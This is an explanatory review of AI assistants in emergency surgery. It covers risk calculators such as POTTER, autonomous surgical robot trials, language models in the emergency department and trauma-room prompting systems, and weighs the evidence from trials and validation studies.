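# AI assistants in emergency surgery: evidence of safety, reliance by clinicians, and what happens when the system fails

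## What an AI assistant does in an emergency operation

Emergency surgery is surgery that cannot wait for normal planning, usually because the patient needs it within minutes to a day. Examples include removing an inflamed appendix or gallbladder, freeing a blocked bowel and stopping bleeding after an injury. An AI assistant is software that gives a clinician a prediction, a recommendation or a marked image during care, or makes an automatic adjustment, while the clinician stays in charge. Such software is further along in planned surgery than in emergencies. De Simone, Kasongo and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in emergency surgery*, searched the literature up to March 2024 and found many prototypes and retrospective studies but little routine use.

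### Four kinds of assistant, one patient

In this invented case, a 78-year-old woman has had pain under her right ribs for two days. At eleven at night she feels faint and falls on the stairs. She arrives at the hospital with a fever and low blood pressure.

Because she fell, the ambulance crew brings her to the trauma room, where a team checks for injuries in a fixed order. A trauma-room prompting system uses her heart rate, her blood pressure, the minutes since she arrived and a running record of what the team has done. It shows reminders on a screen, such as to repeat the blood pressure, scan the abdomen or give a drug now. Other software for the same room interprets images, including a model Cheng and colleagues built to detect free fluid in the abdomen on the quick bedside ultrasound that trauma teams use. De Simone and colleagues give its accuracy as above 97%, but it had not reached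 real-time clinical practice.

The team finds no injury, but a CT scan shows acute cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder, and part of the wall may be dying. The surgeon on call has to choose between operating tonight and draining the gallbladder through the skin. Risk scores are meant to help with this decision. POTTER, a smartphone calculator derived from 382,960 emergency operations in an American registry, takes in facts such as the patient's age, blood results and other illnesses. It returns her probability of death and of complications within 30 days. A language model takes in text, such as old notes, the scan report or a typed question, and returns text, such as a summary or an argued opinion. Free text is much harder to evaluate than a risk score, which researchers can check against what happened to thousands of patients.

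In an emergency gallbladder removal, the surgeon passes a camera and instruments through small cuts in the abdomen. The main danger is cutting the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, instead of the small duct of the gallbladder. Camera-based guidance marks the live video to help the surgeon. GoNoGoNet colours the areas where dissection is safe and the areas to avoid. CVSNet assesses the critical view of safety, the three visual conditions a surgeon should confirm before cutting the gallbladder's duct and artery.

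Meanwhile, the anaesthetist is watching the patient's blood pressure, which infection and anaesthetic drugs are both lowering. The fourth kind of assistant uses physiological signals to issue a warning or change treatment. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), an overview of the field, lists as examples the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns that blood pressure is likely to fall soon, and automated drug delivery.

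### Inform, recommend, act

These four kinds describe where the software is used, but how an error reaches the patient depends on how much the software does with its own output.

A system that informs gives an estimate or a finding, such as a 12% risk of death, and leaves the decision open. A system that recommends proposes a course of action, such as a trauma-room prompt to give a drug. A system that acts changes something in the operating room without a new command from a person each time. One example already on the market is ScoPilot, a feature of the Maestro robot, whose arms hold the surgeon's keyhole instruments. ScoPilot moves the camera to follow a chosen instrument tip. The maker's filing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), hosted by Innolitics, describes the feature as optional and the surgeon as still in control of the camera. The maker, Moon Surgical (2025), announced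 the FDA's clearance in March 2025.

If POTTER gives the woman a risk that is far too low, a surgeon must still believe the number and decide to operate because of it before the error can harm her. An automatic pump that misreads her blood pressure, however, will deliver the wrong dose until somebody stops it. A system that acts on its own therefore has the greatest need of a fallback, a function or procedure that keeps the patient safe when the assistant cannot be used.

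The boundaries between these categories are less firm than the definitions suggest. GoNoGoNet informs the surgeon only by colouring a picture, but at a tense moment a green area on the screen is very close to an instruction to cut there. A blood pressure warning system becomes an acting system if an engineer connects it to the pump.

### Autonomous surgical robots in 2026

Press coverage tends to confuse these assistants with robots that operate by themselves. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) describes the usual six-level scale of robot autonomy, which comes from Yang and colleagues. At level 0 a person performs every function, and at level 1 the robot assists while a person keeps continuous control. At level 2 the robot performs particular tasks assigned to it. At level 3 a person selects a strategy and the robot carries it out, at level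 4 the robot makes decisions under supervision, and at level 5 it needs no supervision.

Jacobs writes that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4", while De Simone and colleagues place most robots in emergency use at levels 0 to 1. They seem to be describing different machines. ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans* puts the da Vinci, the best-established surgical robot, at level 0 because a surgeon controls its every movement, and puts the experimental SRT-H at level 4. Jacobs's sentence is defensible as a description of a laboratory prototype, but it would badly mislead a patient who took it to describe the local hospital.

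SRT-H, a surgical robot system developed by Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical, uses one model to pick the next step and another to turn that step into robot movements (*Doctors at Stanford, Johns Hopkins, and Optosurgical operate on animal organs*). The robot completed a 17-step phase of gallbladder removal in all eight laboratory trials on animal tissue outside the body, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* ("AI in the operating theatre"). It was slower than a human surgeon, according to Medical Brief. This is a good result on organs that do not bleed or move with breathing, but other work suggests that such skill can be lost when the material changes. In *SurgVIL* (2026), one robot policy completed a needle task 17 times out of 20 on a practice suture pad but only once in 20 on pig liver and gallbladder. The best of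 the sixteen set-ups succeeded 14 times out of 20 on the pig tissue and 9 out of 20 on chicken breast with fake blood.

Tests on live animals are less advanced but increasingly common. HuffPost Greece dates the first landmark to 2022, when a robot called STAR operated on a live pig's bowel. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) reports that its system held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels in a live animal. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded a surgeon's hand movements during appendix removals in four live rabbits and trained a policy on 849 of those recordings. They then had two robot arms operate on four other rabbits, and the robot finished three of the four operations. A surgeon had to tell it which phase came next because the component meant to recognise the phase from video failed with the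 camera used that day, and the paper does not claim full autonomy.

The company Shanghai MicroPort MedBot makes the bolder claim that its robot carried out a bile duct operation on a 30 kg pig in December 2025 with no human help, as reported in The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* and elsewhere. Firstpost's *China's AI robot pulls off complex surgery on pig* adds that 88% of the steps succeeded at the first attempt and that the robot then corrected the rest. This is weak evidence because it rests on a company statement about one pig. Some striking footage involves no autonomy. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes two humanoid robots that removed gallbladders from two live pigs while a senior surgeon steered from a console.

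The closest example in living patients comes from eye surgery. Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* reports that the surgeon Uday Devgan performed ten robotic cataract operations in October 2025. He controlled the robot throughout five of them and supervised it while it did part of the work in the other five. Devgan says there were no complications, but this is the operating surgeon's own account of ten planned operations. None of these tests, on tissue, animals or people, involved an emergency patient.

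### What an emergency changes

De Simone and colleagues describe emergency surgeons as acting quickly on incomplete information, in patients who differ widely. Software performs poorly when information is incomplete or patients vary this much.

The woman's drug list and her last kidney test are in another hospital's records. A risk score needs a value in every field, so a tired doctor guesses or the program fills in a typical value, and the percentage on the screen looks as precise as it would with full data. She is also unstable, so her blood pressure at midnight is a poor guide to her blood pressure at two, and a score that nobody recalculates goes out of date. Her age also makes the score less reliable. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, POTTER's ability to tell high-risk from low-risk patients fell from 0.84 at ages 65 to 74 to 0.71 at 85 and over.

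An inflamed gallbladder is swollen, bleeds easily and sticks to nearby tissue, so the ducts that camera guidance should mark may be hidden. De Simone and colleagues found that developers had tested such guidance mainly in planned operations, so their review has little evidence of how much worse it performs in acute cases. Results from CT scanning hint at a similar problem, where a model from Park and colleagues detected appendicitis with 91.5% accuracy overall but did worse when the disease was early or the appendix had already burst.

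Errors are harder to catch at night. During a planned operation, a surgeon who doubts a coloured overlay can stop, look again and ask a colleague in the next room. In an emergency at two in the morning, with the patient's blood pressure dropping, she has only seconds to decide, and the senior colleague is at home asleep. This pressure makes automation bias more likely, meaning that she follows the system's wrong advice or fails to act because it gave no warning. A surgeon who has used the overlay for years may also have lost some of her ability to read the anatomy without it (deskilling).

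### Measuring accuracy

Studies of these systems often use the same five measures. The examples for the first two use real figures from a model for intussusception, an emergency in children in which one piece of bowel slides inside another.

On X-rays, the model detected 76 of every 100 children with the condition (a sensitivity of 0.76), while radiologists detected 46. Its specificity, the share of children without the condition whom it correctly cleared, was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the radiologists. The model therefore raised 4 false alarms per 100 healthy children, half as many as the radiologists.

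Positive predictive value is the probability that an alarm is right, which is what the clinician at the bedside wants to know when one goes off. It depends on how common the condition is. If 100 of 1,000 children have intussusception, the model would flag 76 correctly and 36 wrongly, a positive predictive value of 68%. If 100 of 10,000 children have it, the same model would flag 76 correctly and 396 wrongly, and the value drops to 16%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, hides this problem. If 3 trauma patients in 100 have free fluid in the abdomen, a program that never reported any fluid would be 97% accurate.

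The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), also called the c-statistic when the outcome is yes-or-no, measures how well a score ranks patients. For mortality, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. POTTER's AUROC of 0.92 for mortality means it would rank about 92 of 100 such pairs correctly.

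Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a score gives 200 patients a 10% risk of death, about 20 of them should die. If 40 die, the score has underestimated the risk by half. Its AUROC may still be excellent, because halving every patient's predicted risk doesn't change their ranking. For the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, calibration matters more than ranking, because her surgeon is weighing her own 12% risk against the danger of waiting.

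### Four levels of evidence

The lowest of four levels of evidence is good accuracy when researchers run the software on recorded data, such as old registry entries, stored scans or operation videos. Most of the studies in the review by De Simone and colleagues, including the very large ones, are at this level.

The second level, feasibility in live use, shows that the system runs fast enough during real care and doesn't get in the way. Nakanuma and colleagues showed this for landmark detection in ten gallbladder operations at one hospital. Some teams begin in shadow mode, where the system runs on live cases but the treating team cannot see its output. This is a safe way to find technical faults, but it doesn't show how people respond to the output.

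At the third level, the question is whether clinicians make different and better decisions with the assistant than without it. El Moheb and colleagues came close to testing this in a comparison covering 150 emergency patients and 15 surgeons. With POTTER, the surgeons' AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.88 for predicting death and from 0.75 to 0.84 for predicting pneumonia. But the study was retrospective and measured predictions rather than decisions. A surgeon can revise a patient's risk from 10% to 15% and still do the same operation.

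The fourth level is the effect on patients, such as fewer deaths, fewer bile duct injuries and shorter stays in intensive care, ideally measured in a trial that randomly assigns patients to care with or without the assistant. Success at the lower levels doesn't guarantee a benefit to patients. For example, a warning of falling blood pressure can always be correct but make no difference if the anaesthetist would have given the same drug a minute later with the same result. In the literature to March 2024, De Simone and colleagues found no prospective study of POTTER's effect on patients, no formal study of the effect of its trauma counterpart, TOP, and no robust evidence that the diagnostic models had improved patients' outcomes.

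## Risk scores and language models for deciding on an operation

A surgeon deciding whether to remove the 78-year-old woman's gallbladder tonight can get a risk estimate from POTTER in a minute or two. How much weight to give the estimate depends on where it comes from, how accurate such estimates have been, and whether a different one would change the decision.

### How a tree turns answers into a risk

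POTTER uses a decision tree, in which the doctor's answer to each question, such as whether the patient is on a ventilator, determines the next question. Bertsimas and colleagues, who introduced the calculator in *Surgical Risk Is Not Linear* (2018), report that predicting death takes between 4 and 11 questions. Each path through the tree ends at a group of past patients with matching answers, and the share of that group who died becomes the new patient's predicted risk. For example, if 240 of 2,000 patients in the group died (invented numbers), the screen shows 12%.

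Older scores mostly add up points. A low level of albumin, a blood protein that falls in serious illness, adds the same number of points for every patient. In a decision tree, albumin can strongly affect the prediction for some patients and not be used at all for others. *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections*, a review of scores for a different surgical emergency, attributes the method's accuracy to this flexibility.

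The tree gives two patients the same risk if they have the same answers to its questions, however much they differ otherwise. A doctor can retrace the few answers behind one prediction, but *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* points out that the full tree has hundreds of decision points, which makes it hard to understand why the risk came out as it did.

A more basic limit on using POTTER to decide whether to operate is that its registry contains only people who had an operation. The 12% is therefore the woman's risk if she has surgery, and POTTER has no comparable figure for draining the gallbladder or waiting until morning.

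### How well POTTER ranks patients

Bertsimas and colleagues built POTTER's trees on operations from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on operations from 2014. POTTER's c-statistic for death was 0.916, compared with 0.898 for the American College of Surgeons' general calculator, 0.891 for the Emergency Surgery Score, and 0.874 for the ASA class, a single grade for the patient's overall health before surgery. POTTER's lead over the ASA class is real but modest, given that the grade takes seconds to assign.

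POTTER has the advantage of being trained on emergency cases. According to *The use of POTTER (Predictive Optimal Trees in Emergency Surgery Risk) calculator*, a validation study from Brazil, most older scores were based on planned surgery, where complications and deaths can be up to eight times less common. The Brazilian team followed 194 patients, and De Simone and colleagues describe the calculator's performance in that study as satisfactory.

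Panossian and colleagues ran a stronger test at two American academic hospitals. They followed 361 patients who had an emergency laparotomy, an operation that opens the abdomen, between 2020 and 2022. Nearly a quarter died within 30 days. The American College of Surgeons' *POTTER Risk Calculator Is Accurate and User-Friendly for EGS Laparotomy Patients* (2024) reports a c-statistic of 0.90 for death and between 0.80 and 0.89 for individual complications. The score still predicted outcomes well in very sick patients, years after the data used to build it were collected.

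The low figure of 0.71 for patients aged 85 and over comes from Maurer, Chetlur and colleagues (2023), who tested POTTER on 29,366 registry patients aged 65 and over and found a c-statistic for death of 0.80 across the whole group. Part of the drop with age arises because the c-statistic measures how well a model ranks pairs of patients by risk. A group of mixed ages contains many pairs that are easy to rank, such as a healthy 30-year-old with appendicitis and an 88-year-old in shock, and a study of the very old leaves those pairs out. Ranking them correctly doesn't help a surgeon treating an 88-year-old, so the lower figure is the relevant one for that decision. Among the over-65s, the c-statistics for complications were higher than for death, at 0.90 for septic shock and 0.85 for kidney failure.

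### Surgeons' own estimates

Experienced surgeons also estimate risk, usually without giving a number. In *Artificial intelligence versus surgeon gestalt in predicting risk of emergency general surgery* (2023), El Moheb and colleagues compared surgeons' estimates with POTTER's. They followed 150 emergency patients for 30 days after surgery and wrote case summaries describing how each patient had first presented. They then randomly assigned 15 surgeons to predict the outcomes unaided and 15 to predict them after using POTTER. The table gives the AUROC for each outcome.

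| Outcome within 30 days | POTTER alone | Surgeons alone | Surgeons with POTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.880 | 0.841 | 0.870 |
| Bleeding that needed transfusion | 0.832 | 0.735 | 0.811 |
| Pneumonia | 0.837 | 0.753 | 0.803 |
| Ventilator dependence | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.834 |
| Septic shock | 0.816 | 0.820 | 0.712 |

De Simone and colleagues report that surgeons using POTTER scored 0.88 for predicting death and 0.84 for predicting pneumonia, but those are POTTER's scores without a surgeon, and the surgeons' actual gains from using it were smaller.

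For death, bleeding and pneumonia, surgeons predicted better with POTTER than without it, but still worse than POTTER alone. For ventilator dependence, POTTER's predictions were much better than the surgeons' own, yet surgeons who saw them did no better, which suggests that they discounted them. For septic shock, surgeons alone and POTTER alone did equally well, but surgeons who had consulted POTTER did much worse. This may be chance, as there were only 15 surgeons in a group, but it is still a reason not to assume that a good doctor using a good tool will do better than either alone.

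In *Accuracy of Risk Estimation for Surgeons Versus Risk Calculators* (Huckaby, Dadashzadeh and colleagues, 2022), 17 surgeons at a large referral hospital in Pittsburgh wrote down their risk estimates just before operating on 150 emergency patients. Their c-statistic for predicting death was 0.843, nearly the same as the POTTER risk calculator's 0.848.

The unaided surgeons performed almost equally well in both studies, so seeing the patient in person doesn't explain why POTTER outperformed surgeons in one study and only matched them in the other. POTTER performed worse in Pittsburgh. Huckaby and colleagues mention that many of their patients came from other hospitals, sometimes after delays, and that many had received transplants, details the calculator doesn't fully capture. But only 23 patients died, and a difference of 0.03 between two studies of this size may be due to chance.

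Huckaby and colleagues also conclude that both the surgeons and POTTER underestimated the risks. Fifteen per cent of the patients died, while the median predicted risk was 8.5% from the surgeons and 4.8% from POTTER. This comparison exaggerates the error because the death rate should be compared with the mean prediction, not the median. If nine patients have a 5% risk and one has a 95% risk, the median is 5%, but 14% of such patients would be expected to die even if the predictions were perfectly calibrated. The kidney figures are stronger evidence that POTTER underestimated risk. It gave three-quarters of the patients a risk of 4% or less, but 10% of those at risk went on to need dialysis or similar treatment. The surgeons' median estimate was 10%.

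### What "high risk" means for one patient

A hospital that wants staff to act on a score often sets a cut-off and labels everyone above it high-risk. Suppose 1,000 emergency patients have a mortality of 10%, and the score has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80% at the chosen cut-off. It flags 80 of the 100 patients who will die and 180 of the 900 who will survive. Most of the 260 patients labelled high-risk therefore survive, although their mortality is 31%, compared with just under 3% (20 of 740) among the rest.

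At the same risk-score cut-off, a smaller share of flagged patients will die in a hospital with lower mortality. *Predictive Models and Artificial Intelligence for Risk Stratification in Emergency Abdominal Surgery* (2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, puts mortality after emergency laparotomy below 5% in selected low-risk groups and above 20% in elderly or unstable patients. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 17% of flagged patients would die where mortality is 5%, and 50% where it is 20%.

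Whether 180 false labels are tolerable depends on how staff use them. If staff monitor labelled patients more closely after surgery, the false labels take up staff time and some intensive care beds that other patients may need. If surgeons decide not to operate because of the label, 180 people who would have survived the operation may not get it. A cut-off that works for choosing whom to monitor could therefore do great harm if it is used to decide who has surgery.

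### An accurate score that changed one plan in 644

The MARS-ED trial in Maastricht tested what doctors do with an accurate risk score during live care. Its patients were adults whom internal medicine specialists assessed in the emergency department, so the evidence comes from emergency medicine, not surgery. The score, RISKINDEX, estimates the risk of death within 31 days from age, sex and the blood tests available in the first two hours. According to *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol*, the score had earlier reached AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 at three other hospitals.

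ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) summarises the trial, which randomised 1,303 patients, 644 to care in which the doctor saw the RISKINDEX score and 659 to standard care. RISKINDEX had an AUROC of 0.84, lower than before but higher than the 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' intuition. The researchers measured intuition by asking doctors whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, how worried they were and how ill the patient seemed.

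Seeing the score changed the treatment plan for one of 644 patients. Forty-five patients died in each group, and hospital admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar. The trial took place in a single hospital and was too small to settle whether the score affects most of those outcomes, but it is strong evidence that seeing the score rarely changed doctors' plans.

Doctors almost never acted on the RISKINDEX score, even though it was higher than they expected in 27% of cases and lower in 25%. These figures don't fit the explanation that the score only confirmed what doctors already knew.

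The timing probably accounts for part of this. Doctors saw the score after a complete assessment, when they already had a preliminary plan, so it could affect treatment only by changing that plan. The content of the score matters at least as much, because a risk of death doesn't point to any particular treatment. A doctor who learns that a patient's risk is 20% rather than 8% may already be giving the right antibiotics and fluids, and the score doesn't show what else to do.

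### A score tied to one decision

Shao and colleagues (2026) had a very different result in a randomised trial, which covered planned surgery for rectal cancer rather than emergencies. After removing the diseased bowel, the surgeon joins the two ends, and the join sometimes leaks, which can be life-threatening. As a precaution, the surgeon can make a temporary ileostomy, an opening (stoma) in the skin through which a loop of small bowel drains into a bag while the join heals. Routine use of these stomas reduces leaks that cause symptoms, but it also worsens bowel function and leads to more permanent stomas and kidney injury (Buchwald and Rutegård, 2023, *Selective defunctioning stoma approach in low anterior resection for rectal cancer (SELSA)*).

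Shao and colleagues randomised 872 patients with rectal cancer. In one group, surgeons used their own discretion to decide whether to create an ileostomy. In the other, a model called RTID guided that decision by predicting the risk of a leak. EMJ's *Machine Learning Optimises Ileostomy Use in Rectal Cancer* reports that, among the 750 patients in the final analysis, 40.5% of the discretion group and 18.6% of the model group got an ileostomy. Leaks occurred in 2.7% of the discretion group and 2.4% of the model group.

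The leak rates offer only limited reassurance because they represent about ten patients in one group and nine in the other. By a rough calculation, numbers this small are compatible with the model raising the leak rate by almost two percentage points, nearly doubling it. The researchers say the trial was too small to show that the leak rate was no worse with the model.

The trial also reports that "unnecessary" stomas fell from 41.3% to 17.7%. These percentages are consistent with counting every stoma in a patient without a leak as unnecessary. That definition is too harsh on the surgeons, since some of those joins may have held because of the stoma. The drop in total ileostomies is the firmer finding because it doesn't depend on how "unnecessary" is defined.

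RTID's task was much easier than RISKINDEX's because its prediction informed a single yes-or-no decision that surgeons had to make anyway, whether to make a stoma. There was also plenty of room for change, because surgeons deciding without RTID made a stoma in four out of ten patients, while fewer than three in a hundred had a leak. RTID may not have needed exceptional accuracy. *Machine learning prediction of anastomotic leak after low anterior resection* cites two earlier leak models with AUROCs of only 0.64 and 0.72, well below RISKINDEX's. If RTID's accuracy is closer to theirs than to RISKINDEX's, it achieved more despite ranking patients less well, because its prediction was tied to the right decision and RISKINDEX's was not tied to any.

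None of this applies directly to the woman with the inflamed gallbladder, because her surgeon has an hour or two to complete the records that a model needs, rather than the weeks that cancer surgeons have.

### Language models in the emergency department

Unlike a risk score, a language model can use free text and can directly address whether to operate. It can therefore also fail in two ways that a risk score mostly cannot.

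The model may state something with no basis in the record. It generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, and a likely sentence can be false for this patient. If the woman's notes don't mention blood thinners, a summary may still say that she takes none, because summaries of surgical patients so often include that line. If she does take one, the surgeon won't find out until she bleeds during the operation.

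The second failure is missing context, which can make the advice wrong even when every statement in it is true. If the surgeon enters the scan result and blood tests but forgets to mention severe heart disease, the model may give a persuasive case for an operation that the patient is unlikely to survive. Checking the answer against the record exposes invented facts, but it won't expose an omission unless the doctor also considers what information the model lacked. Connecting the model to the hospital's records helps with both problems, though it can't supply a drug list held at another hospital.

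Both failures are silent, because the wrong output looks normal and raises no alarm. A calculator is cruder but safer in this respect. Huckaby and colleagues could not calculate scores for some patients because blood results were missing, which made the gap obvious. A language model will usually produce a fluent answer even from incomplete data.

Early tests were discouraging. UCSF's *When It Comes to Emergency Care, ChatGPT Overprescribes* (2024) reported that the model could not match a doctor's judgement in the emergency department, and the study's lead author, Chris Williams, warned clinicians not to trust such models blindly. That result applies to the models of its day and is weak evidence about what current ones can do. Current models still need to be tested on live patients, which few teams have done.

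*ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* compared the model with doctors on taking a history, suggesting diagnoses, choosing tests and deciding whether to admit. It covered 32 patients in early 2024. A study of that size can show that the comparison is feasible, but it can't establish that the model is safe. Even if the model had made no dangerous errors in 32 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 9%. Patients who walk into an emergency department are also generally much less ill than those who need an operation that night.

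The most relevant recent study is *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in August. It tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, in the emergency department of a large referral hospital. The researchers ran it as a stage 1 evaluation under DECIDE-AI, a guideline for the first small-scale studies of such systems in live care. According to the journal's summary, the integration was safe, but clinicians used the system less and less over the four-week study.

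A four-week pilot can pick up common problems but will probably miss a rare fatal one, so "safe" has a limited meaning here. The fall in use is at least as informative, because the system can only improve decisions when doctors consult it. The novelty may have worn off, or the answers may have taken too long to read for what they added. Clinicians may also have learned which patients the system helped with and stopped consulting it for the rest, which would be a good sign.

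A team working on sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to infection, added a language model to COMPOSER, its existing prediction model, which warns of sepsis four to six hours before the signs appear. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), an abstract from an emergency medicine conference in May, reports in its title that clinicians accepted the tool more readily and that antibiotics were not delayed. This finding is preliminary, and greater acceptance does not show that patients benefit, since doctors can also accept a wrong alert. Unlike a risk of death alone, however, a sepsis warning has an obvious next step.

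### When an accurate score changes the decision

Suppose, for illustration, that draining the woman's gallbladder carries a 15% risk of death, and the surgeon puts the risk of operating at 10%. If POTTER returns 12%, that may well be the better estimate, but surgery still looks safer and the plan stays the same. An estimate of 22% would make drainage look safer and give the surgeon a reason to reconsider. A more accurate estimate is useful here only if it is above 15% and arrives before the surgeon has booked the theatre and told the family.

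A better AUROC often doesn't change decisions, because most patients' risk is far from the level at which the surgeon would choose differently. A fit 25-year-old with appendicitis will usually have the operation whether the risk of death is 0.1% or 0.3%, and a patient with a burst bowel may have no realistic alternative even at 30%. The score could matter for patients near that level, but many of them are old and frail, and POTTER is least accurate at ranking risk among the oldest patients. The surgeon also needs to know the risk of not operating. A calculator built on people who had surgery can't estimate that, so the surgeon has to guess.

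A score can still be useful after the surgeon has decided to operate. Gebran and colleagues developed a version of POTTER that predicts whether a patient will need intensive care, and De Simone and colleagues give its c-statistic as 0.88. This prediction can inform a practical decision, because staff have to find the bed before the operation ends. Bertsimas and colleagues, like Huckaby and colleagues, see talking to patients and families as the main use of risk scores. Counting changed treatment plans, as in MARS-ED, might miss much of the effect of those conversations. For example, an 88-year-old who hears that four in ten people like him die after this operation may turn it down, or may agree to it and call his children beforehand.

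## Systems that prompt the team in the trauma room

A prompt in the trauma room points to a concrete step, such as putting in a second drip, unlike the risk score in the Maastricht trial. Trauma teams have to take many such steps quickly. *Trauma resuscitation errors and computer-assisted decision support* (Fitzgerald, Cameron and colleagues, 2011) found that treating a severely injured adult required a critical decision every 72 seconds, or about 25 in the first half hour.

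### From the patient's data to a prompt

The system at the Alfred Hospital in Melbourne is rule-based, so it compares the patient's data with rules that people wrote in advance. *Challenges to Real-Time Decision Support in Health Care*, by Fitzgerald, Farrow and colleagues, describes its design. *Algorithm-Based Decision Support System Guides Trauma Staff During Initial Treatment* (2021), published on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, explains how staff use it.

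When the ambulance crew calls ahead, a nurse acting as scribe types their report into the software. Once the patient arrives, monitors send the software the heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and temperature. The nurse types in the rest, including the patient's level of consciousness and each treatment the team gives.

The software checks all this against more than 40 algorithms, which the hospital's staff adapted from published ones. Each algorithm has a starting condition and a series of yes-or-no decisions. Low blood pressure, for example, can trigger prompts to control visible bleeding, give blood and check for air or blood trapped in the chest. Prompts appear on a large overhead screen in order of urgency. The nurse enters the team leader's response to each prompt, which determines what appears next. If the team ignores a prompt, a menu opens for the nurse to record why.

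The system depends heavily on that nurse. *Completeness and Audibility of Verbal Orders for Medications and Blood Products* describes a trauma centre where doctors give orders aloud and enter them in the electronic record only after the head-to-toe examination. Software that relied on the record alone would therefore lag well behind the team. A scribe avoids this delay, but if she mishears an order, the screen may show a reminder for a drug the patient has already had, or fail to show one for a drug the patient still needs.

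A doctor who doubts a rule-based prompt can look up the rule behind it, and the hospital can correct a bad rule. But the system can't handle a problem nobody wrote a rule for. The 78-year-old woman with the inflamed gallbladder has low blood pressure after a fall, so a trauma algorithm will appropriately prompt the team to look for bleeding, but it won't prompt them to give antibiotics if it has no rule for infection.

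Other systems instead learn patterns from past patients' data. The model in *A Machine Learning Trauma Triage Model for Critical Care Transport* used vital signs recorded continuously on the way to hospital to predict whether a patient would receive a life-saving intervention within a given two-minute period. Such a model may pick up patterns that no guideline covers, but a doctor can't trace its prediction to a rule. The transport model's undertriage rate, or how often it underestimated the need for treatment, was 21.3%, far above the US goal of 5% or less.

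### The Melbourne trial

Fitzgerald and colleagues tested the rule-based system between January 2006 and February 2008. Two of the hospital's four trauma bays displayed prompts. The randomised comparison covered 435 patients treated with prompts and 436 without. A baseline group of 300 patients had been treated before the hospital installed the software. Reviewers watched video of the resuscitations and counted departures from the algorithms during the first 30 minutes.

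The average number of errors per patient was 2.53 in the baseline group, 2.30 in the randomised control group and 2.13 in the randomised group with prompts. The difference of 0.17 between the randomised groups, about one fewer error for every six patients, was statistically significant (P = 0.04). The larger difference of 0.23 between the baseline and control groups, neither of which had prompts, was not significant (P = 0.21). The baseline group's smaller size doesn't seem enough to explain why, so the benefit in the randomised comparison is best treated as borderline.

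The share of resuscitations without any error rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. Even with prompts, nearly four in five patients experienced at least one error. According to AHRQ PSNet, the 16.0% comes from the baseline group, so the rise includes the effect of anything else that changed at the hospital in the meantime.

*TraumaFlow* (Neumann, Vogel and colleagues, 2024) gives a much lower figure, with diagnostic and treatment errors in about 10% of acute trauma cases. Much of the gap probably comes from how errors were defined, since the Melbourne reviewers counted departures from a detailed set of algorithms. The same algorithms generated the prompts, so the trial partly measured whether doctors were more likely to follow instructions they could see. Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Trauma Reception and Resuscitation Project*, lists it as open label, meaning staff knew which patients had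 the prompts.

Results for patients are less circular. Aspiration pneumonia, a lung infection caused by inhaling material such as vomit, affected 2.5% of patients whose teams received prompts (about 11 patients) and 5.3% of the randomised controls (about 23). The difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.046). Patients in the prompted group also received less blood, which AHRQ PSNet links to better use of pressure dressings. Errors in managing shock barely differed between the randomised groups, at 0.55 and 0.58 per patient. The trial's registration lists lower mortality as an aim, but the published abstract reports no effect on deaths.

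The Alfred then made the system compulsory in all its trauma bays, so it no longer had a control group. By 2018 staff had used the system in 35,000 resuscitations, which shows that a busy hospital can keep such a system running for years. Centres in China, India and Saudi Arabia have also installed it.

### TraumaFlow in 30 live cases

TraumaFlow, a tablet system developed in Leipzig, performed very well in simulation. Vogel, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *In vitro evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support system*, asked 11 final-year medical students and three residents to lead the treatment of a manikin in two staged emergencies. The participants completed an average of 6.6 of 12 critical tasks without the tablet and 11.6 with it. But everyone used the tablet in the second emergency, after a practice run, and the tasks came from the same guidelines as the software.

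Bruckelt, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system*, then tested TraumaFlow on real patients. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 18 residents used it in 30 cases at University Hospital Leipzig. The tablet-based system asks for information during treatment, fills in much of the written record and makes recommendations based on trauma guidelines. The researchers did not test machine learning, which they describe as a possible next step.

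The first author watched the teams and recorded 74 prompts that influenced or contradicted what they were doing. The true number was higher, because teams carried out many steps without discussing them.

| What happened to the prompt | Share of the 74 | Most common examples |
|---|---|---|
| The team acted on it and might otherwise have missed the step | 37% | Two intravenous lines (6), checking tetanus vaccination (6), full physical examination (4) |
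| The team neither followed nor discussed it | 47% | Tranexamic acid (10) |
| It was inappropriate for the patient | 16% | Immobilising the neck without evidence of a neck injury (8), tetanus booster without an open wound (3) |

Most of the examples in the first row are quick, low-risk steps. Giving tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood clots hold, is a more consequential decision. The ten ignored prompts may have been missed treatments, or doctors may have been right to withhold the drug because they could see that the patient was not bleeding much. Bruckelt and colleagues describe these patients only as having "potential indications" for the drug.

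The display may also explain some of the silence. In Melbourne the whole team could see the prompts, and ignoring one opened a menu. In Leipzig the prompts appeared on one doctor's tablet, where the rest of the team could easily miss them.

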